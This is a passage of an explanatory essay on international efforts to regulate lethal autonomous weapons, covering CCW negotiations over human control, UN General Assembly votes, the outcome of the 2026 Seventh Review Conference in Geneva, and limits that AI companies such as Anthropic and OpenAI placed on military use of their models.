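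It was also disputed whether the phrase created a new duty, so two governments could accept the same wording but interpret it differently. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved human judgement and control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, which suggests a new duty. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. It also held that nothing in the report should serve as a step towards a binding treaty, according to another United Nations transcript.

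The definition became more exact. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its main function or what its designers intended. A robotic sentry with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even when a soldier approves every shot. He also distinguished, in almost the same way as the Pentagon's directive, between a formation that the attackers have selected and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses.

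Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the definition and the affirmation that the law requires human control and judgement, but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. Austria similarly complained a few days later that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some fundamental, and had important paragraphs deleted, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

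### The votes in New York

Governments frustrated by the consensus rule also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. Its disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, supported one each year from 2023 to 2025:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report collecting governments' views |
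| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva elements, with a view to future negotiation |

The full Assembly later adopted all three by large majorities. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, joining Russia.

These numbers overstate the support for a treaty, because the resolutions asked for little. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution mentioned "future negotiation" without setting a date, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "a modest approach". A better measure is how many states said they were ready to negotiate in Geneva. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Because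 the CCW decides by consensus, that majority could not start negotiations there on its own.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the countries that want a treaty agree that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Under those laws, a commander may not use a robot to attack civilians, or send one out knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The two sides disagree about whether these general rules are enough.

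Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for imposing extra restrictions in advance. He expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war, which is close to Ronald Arkin's hope. He agreed that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide its form and methods.

This position has reasonable arguments behind it. The laws of war have remained workable through the arrival of aircraft, submarines and guided missiles because they regulate what an attack does, whatever the technology. A treaty with detailed technical limits could be out of date by the time countries ratified it. It could also forbid a weapon that protected civilians better than the alternatives. A government that ignores the existing ban on attacking civilians will probably ignore a new protocol too.

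Austria argued that countries need legal clarity because a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. Türkiye argued the other side, but its statement supports Austria's point by showing that "existing law" is not quite the same for every army. Türkiye noted that it has not joined the 1977 protocol, and said that each "must" in the report applies to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go.

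The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* argues that people who activate an autonomous weapon probably won't know exactly who or what it will strike. Existing rules set no limit on how long a commander may leave such a weapon running, but a treaty could set one.

The case for new rules is stronger on this point than the case against, but only if the rules are specific. The law already forbids killing the farmer on purpose, and a treaty that repeated this with the words "control and human judgement" would do little to protect him. A treaty that required a time limit, a marked area and somebody watching would protect him more, and a ban on targeting people would protect him most. For people who object to machines deciding to kill at all, that ban is the reason to have a treaty, because existing law has no such principle.

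### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August, the heads of the UN and the ICRC had warned that the autonomous targeting of humans was a "moral red line" that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). They wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start immediately. ICRC (2026) had asked states to use the conference to launch talks on a new protocol.

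On the first evening, Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, showed a Peruvian colleague a compromise he had typed on his phone, according to WOZ. Under it, states would open the way to negotiations and decide later whether the agreement should be legally binding or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann went to look for the American and Russian delegates.

Russia had already demanded a rule change to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. From Tuesday, the talks on autonomous weapons therefore took place in informal sessions closed to the public, so outsiders know little about who conceded what.

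Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Being open to negotiating a treaty is a weaker commitment than supporting one, and the number comes from a group that campaigns for a treaty, but it still points to a large majority.

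The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia repeated that existing law already covered the weapons and that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Either country alone could have blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, said in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" but agreed to "elaborate".

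In the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the states agreed that the Group of Governmental Experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni expected the group to work out which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, which would preserve the two-tier approach.

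Wollenmann's idea of postponing the legal question had worked, but the explicit promise of negotiations was gone. The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023 because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself, not only "elements". Its legal form is undecided, as it was for Veruggio's group in 2006, when the *Roboethics Roadmap* listed options ranging from oaths to conventions.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate watered down and said delaying a treaty endangered civilians. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was disappointed that states had planned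 no urgent action while the technology was advancing so fast.

Switzerland, which had chaired the conference, had a reason to present it as a success, and the campaigners had a reason to keep up the pressure. The Swiss are right that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible that week. But the rule will still apply in 2028, and so far neither the United States nor Russia has signaled that it would accept a binding protocol. The most likely result within the CCW is probably a non-binding text, or a binding one that requires little more than existing law.

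The supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then include a ban on targeting people. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. Such a treaty might still make these weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

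None of these plans would apply to the police, because the CCW governs armed conflict. The treaty would not cover a police force that let a robot decide when to fire tear gas at a demonstration, regardless of what the experts write by 2028.

### Limits set by AI companies

While governments argued, some companies set their own limits. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software later used in Iran. Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, but dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons.

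Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the US military but kept restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February 2026. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

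This is an argument for waiting, much like Arkin's case for a moratorium. Anthropic could drop the limit if the models became good enough, because the argument does not rest on Asaro's or Heyns's view that a machine should never decide to kill. For the time being, the limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use a lawful tool. That objection has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But a manufacturer is usually allowed to refuse a use for which it thinks its product is unsafe, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

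On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

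OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. According to the extract it published, the military may not use its system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement but allows officials to approve weapons that select their own targets. The clause by itself therefore adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions.

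OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. This is a more practical limit, since a drone that depended on a distant data centre would lose its guidance if the enemy jammed the link. The military could still use the model to draw up a list of targets, or put another company's software on the drone.

The European Union's AI Act restricts many civilian uses of AI but exempts systems that are exclusively for military purposes. A company's limits on weapons therefore depend mostly on its contracts and its willingness to lose them. Like an engineer's oath, these limits don't stop someone else from doing the work. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of such weapons, but the Pentagon had a replacement supplier by the end of the day.
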